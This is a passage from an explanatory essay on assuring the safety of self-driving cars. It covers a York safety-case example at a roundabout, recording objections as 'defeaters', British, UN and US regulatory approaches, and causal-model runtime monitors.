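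Networks have improved since then, but the first reason doesn't depend on their accuracy. An engineer who adds 10,000 night pictures to the training data still can't use any table to work out how much risk that removes. *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy* (Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2025) likewise describes gaps that engineers must close before they can assure such systems as well as conventional ones.

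### A safety argument for a roundabout

*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) describes how to build a safety case step by step. The University of York published version 1.1 in July 2026. One example is a car about to turn right at a British roundabout, where a cyclist may be coming from the right.

The engineers first define the operating context, which covers what the car does by itself, the conditions it works in, and the scenarios it will meet. It has to be detailed enough that, for example, a shuttle in a pedestrian area has separate entries for children and adults, but too many entries make the analysis unmanageable. The list of scenarios can't be complete, so the engineers have to argue that it is good enough.

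For each decision the car could make, they then look for hazardous scenarios by comparing what is really there with what the car's world model contains.

| Cyclist really there? | Cyclist in the world model? | Decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Wait | Safe |
| Yes | Yes | Enter | Possible collision, from a bad decision |
| Yes | No | Enter | Possible collision, from a missed detection |
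| No | Yes | Wait | Needless stop, and perhaps a rear-end collision |
| No | No | Enter | Safe |

The York method defines the hazardous scenario as the real cyclist and the car's decision to enter, and treats the contents of the world model only as a possible cause. This is sensible, because a missed cyclist then counts as a hazard even though nothing inside the car looks wrong.

The next step is the safe operating concept, a set of requirements on behaviour that someone outside the car could observe. For example, one requirement might be that the car shall wait if a cyclist would reach its path within four seconds. At 18 km/h, a cyclist covers 20 metres in that time, so engineers could require the detector to report cyclists from at least 20 metres away. An electric bicycle at 25 km/h covers 28 metres, so the safety case has to record and justify the assumed speed. The concept can also restrict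 how the car drives after a failure. For example, it might allow a shuttle that loses its long-range sensors to continue slowly to a safe place.

The engineers then use prompt words to examine the design for failures. "Less" means the system detects fewer objects than are present, and "intermittent" means detections come and go. "Erroneous but credible" covers an object list that looks normal but omits the cyclist. Possible remedies include a different type of sensor, a lower speed or a new requirement.

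The last step is to provide evidence from tests, simulations or proofs. For tests, the engineers must explain why the test cases cover enough of the requirements, conditions, combinations of conditions and rare events.

The whole argument supports the claim that the car is "sufficiently safe", but the guidance relies on others to define that phrase. It points out that the engineers who build the car usually judge whether the risk is acceptable, although passengers and other road users bear it.

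### Writing the objections into the case

People who write a safety case want it to succeed, so they may not look hard for its weaknesses. Assurance 2.0, a method by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, requires them to record "defeaters", reasons why a claim might be false. They must answer each one or openly accept it as a remaining risk. The table lists some defeaters for the claim that the detector reports cyclists 20 metres away.

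| Objection | Possible answer |
|---|---|
| The tests included no electric or cargo bicycles | Test with them, or require a longer range |
| The labels came from the car's own recordings, so they omit cyclists hidden by a hedge | Compare with a roadside camera |
| Engineers retrained the detector after the tests | Run the tests again |
| Rain affects the camera and the lidar together | Test both at once in rain, or keep the car parked |

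Each unanswered objection reveals a gap that a list of passed tests would not show. Cruise could have applied this method to its claim that a car should clear the lane after a minor collision. An obvious objection is that someone may be underneath the car. Cruise's engineers might have dismissed that as too unlikely, but they would have had to record their reasons.

Somebody still has to think of the objection, and Chen and colleagues list confirmation bias among the method's unsolved problems. For the requirements, the testing and the period after launch, they propose considering the same six headings, borrowed from factory quality control: people, machines, materials, methods, measurement and environment. An engineer who reaches "measurement" might think to question the labels. Chen and colleagues, one of whom works for the self-driving company Wayve, want this to produce a complete set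 of safety arguments. That is too much to expect, because although the headings make it harder to skip a subject, engineers can't tell from them whether the list under each one is complete.

### "Careful and competent"

Laws specify even less than standards do. Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle passes the self-driving test if it can travel autonomously "safely and legally". The government must publish safety principles to guide that judgement. According to Lewis Silkin's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026), the principles must aim for cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for safer roads overall. The second aim is an average, so a fleet could meet it without meeting the first.

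"Careful and competent" is already the legal benchmark for human drivers, as the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* explains. A developer has to apply it beforehand to every street, rather than to one driver after the event as a court can. Hawkins and colleagues report that the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, asked people to choose between this standard, a driver who causes no at-fault accidents, and something safer than the average driver. No option won a majority.

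The government has since said that the cars must do better than the average human driver (*Public invited to have their say on self-driving vehicle safety*, 2026). Crash statistics can't show whether a car meets the stricter benchmark, for the same reason that Waymo can't compare its cars with sober, attentive drivers.

The draft principles came out on 17 June 2026. They cover vehicle control, anticipating and reacting to hazards, traffic rules, interaction with other road users, and adapting to road conditions. ITS UK's *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026) supports them as a "strong and sensible foundation". But a principle about anticipating hazards doesn't determine how fast a vehicle should pass a parked van. The consultation closed in September, and the final text is due to go to Parliament in 2027, according to the insurance brokers' association BIBA (2026). At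 the end of 2026, Britain had a legal test for self-driving and a pilot programme, but no final principles for applying the test.

### Approval before the drive, or recall after it

The United Nations regulations adopted in June 2026 also rely on the developer's own argument that the system is safe. The UN working groups' approach combines this safety case with an audit of the company's safety management, tests on tracks and public roads, and monitoring in service. New UN regulations normally take at least six months to come into force, so manufacturers probably could not yet use these at the end of 2026.

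An older UN rule, Regulation No. 157 on automated lane keeping, puts numbers on the open-ended phrase "competent and careful driver". The modelled driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise that another car is cutting in and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, then brakes at up to 7.6 m/s². The system should avoid any cut-in collision that this driver would avoid. A developer can test this requirement directly, but the model covers only one manoeuvre, and a self-driving city taxi would need a great many such models.

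The United States does not require federal approval before a car goes on sale. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal standards for things like brakes and lights, and NHTSA can investigate and seek a recall if a defect poses an unreasonable risk to safety. States such as California also require their own permits. NHTSA asked whether Cruise's and Waymo's cars had shown "appropriate caution", and closed the Cruise case without defining the term.

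| | Britain | United Nations | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open wording | "Careful and competent" | Free of unreasonable risk | No unreasonable risk to safety |
| Main check | Before authorisation | Before approval | After incidents |
| Status at the end of 2026 | Act passed, principles in draft | Adopted, probably not yet in force | In use, with Waymo's school bus remedy under review |
| Who proposes the numbers | The developer | The developer, except where a rule fixes them | The developer, in its software and recalls |
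| Who can reject them | The Transport Secretary | National approval authorities | NHTSA |

In all three systems, the developer's engineers usually choose the initial values, such as how many seconds a car waits or how far it stays from a cyclist. The systems differ mainly in when an official can object. Under the American approach, companies can launch sooner and regulators can judge real incidents instead of predictions, but the public is exposed to gaps in the specification before anyone corrects them. Where approval is required before launch, an official with enough time and expertise can catch a bad value before anyone is hurt.

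### Monitors from a causal model

Some researchers want to derive the requirements from an explicit causal model, so that fewer requirements depend on an engineer's guess. Zou (2026), in *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, argues that models trained to predict the world are not enough, because they learn which things occur together but not what would happen if conditions changed.

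Suppose human drivers passing a school slow from 40 km/h in clear weather to 20 km/h in fog, and records show one near miss per 1,000 trips in clear weather but only one per 2,000 in fog. A purely predictive model could learn that fog halves the risk. Because the drivers slowed down, the records don't show what would happen to a car that kept going at 40 in fog.

A causal model represents each step separately. Fog shortens the distance at which the car detects people, and speed determines the distance it needs to stop. In the earlier school example, the car needed 14.4 metres to stop from 40 km/h and 9.1 metres from 30 km/h. If fog cuts the detection range to 12 metres, the car can stop in time from 30 km/h but not from 40. Engineers can turn this into a runtime monitor that slows the car whenever its stopping distance exceeds its estimated detection range.

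Zou, Stefanakos and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2026), in *Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy*, propose causal models that computers can check and that combine fixed rules, probabilities and causal links. They hope to use one model for hazard analysis, requirements and monitoring. Their driving examples focus on hazard analysis and requirements, so monitoring is less developed. Burton and colleagues, who also recommend causal models, claim only that these and other extensions to conventional methods "may go some way" to reducing the gaps.

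In *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) give a worked example of a related method, using the object detector in a self-parking car. They used hazard analysis to find the conditions that affect the detector and linked them in a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes with a probability attached to each link. While the car drives, the network estimates from current conditions how well the detector is likely to be working. For example, if a detector misses 2 per cent of people in good light and 10 per cent in the dark, and the probability that it is dark is 80 per cent, the estimated miss rate is 8.4 per cent.

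Such a monitor can detect when misses are likely, which is a good reason for the car to slow down, but it can't detect that the car has just missed someone or react to a cause left out of the model. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) therefore treats any conclusion about safety as conditional on the model's assumptions, which the system must keep checking. Translating a property into a monitor can also introduce mistakes. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) considers using AI models to write the monitors, and warns that engineers must check each one against the original property.

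### Can a safety case justify a decision already taken?

Critics suspect that companies decide to launch before they write the safety case. Chen and colleagues confirm that developers have often built safety cases as a final step, and have sometimes used a popular notation for writing them to document decisions already made. A skilled writer can probably find a plausible argument for almost any design, especially if the same company chooses the claims, the tests and the meaning of "sufficiently safe".

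The best reply is that a checklist also relies on an argument but doesn't state it. As Adler and Klaes point out, an auditor can confirm that a company produced every document a standard requires, yet the reason those documents add up to safety stays implicit. That reason can stop being true without anyone noticing. For instance, older standards assumed that safety functions were fairly simple, which isn't true of a network that recognises pedestrians. An explicit argument states its assumptions, so reviewers can question them. If a factory robot detects workers with an infrared camera, its safety case has to state that body heat shows through their clothing, and a reviewer can ask about thick winter coats.

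The reply is convincing as long as someone outside the project reads the argument and has the power to reject it. The York guidance requires an independent reviewer for the design, and suggests that for high-risk systems the reviewer may have to come from another organisation. It also helps if the developer records its targets before testing. If it commits to detecting 99 per cent of cyclists and the detector finds 98.8 per cent, it can still lower the target to 98.5 and explain why, but a reviewer who has both versions will see that the target changed after the result came in.
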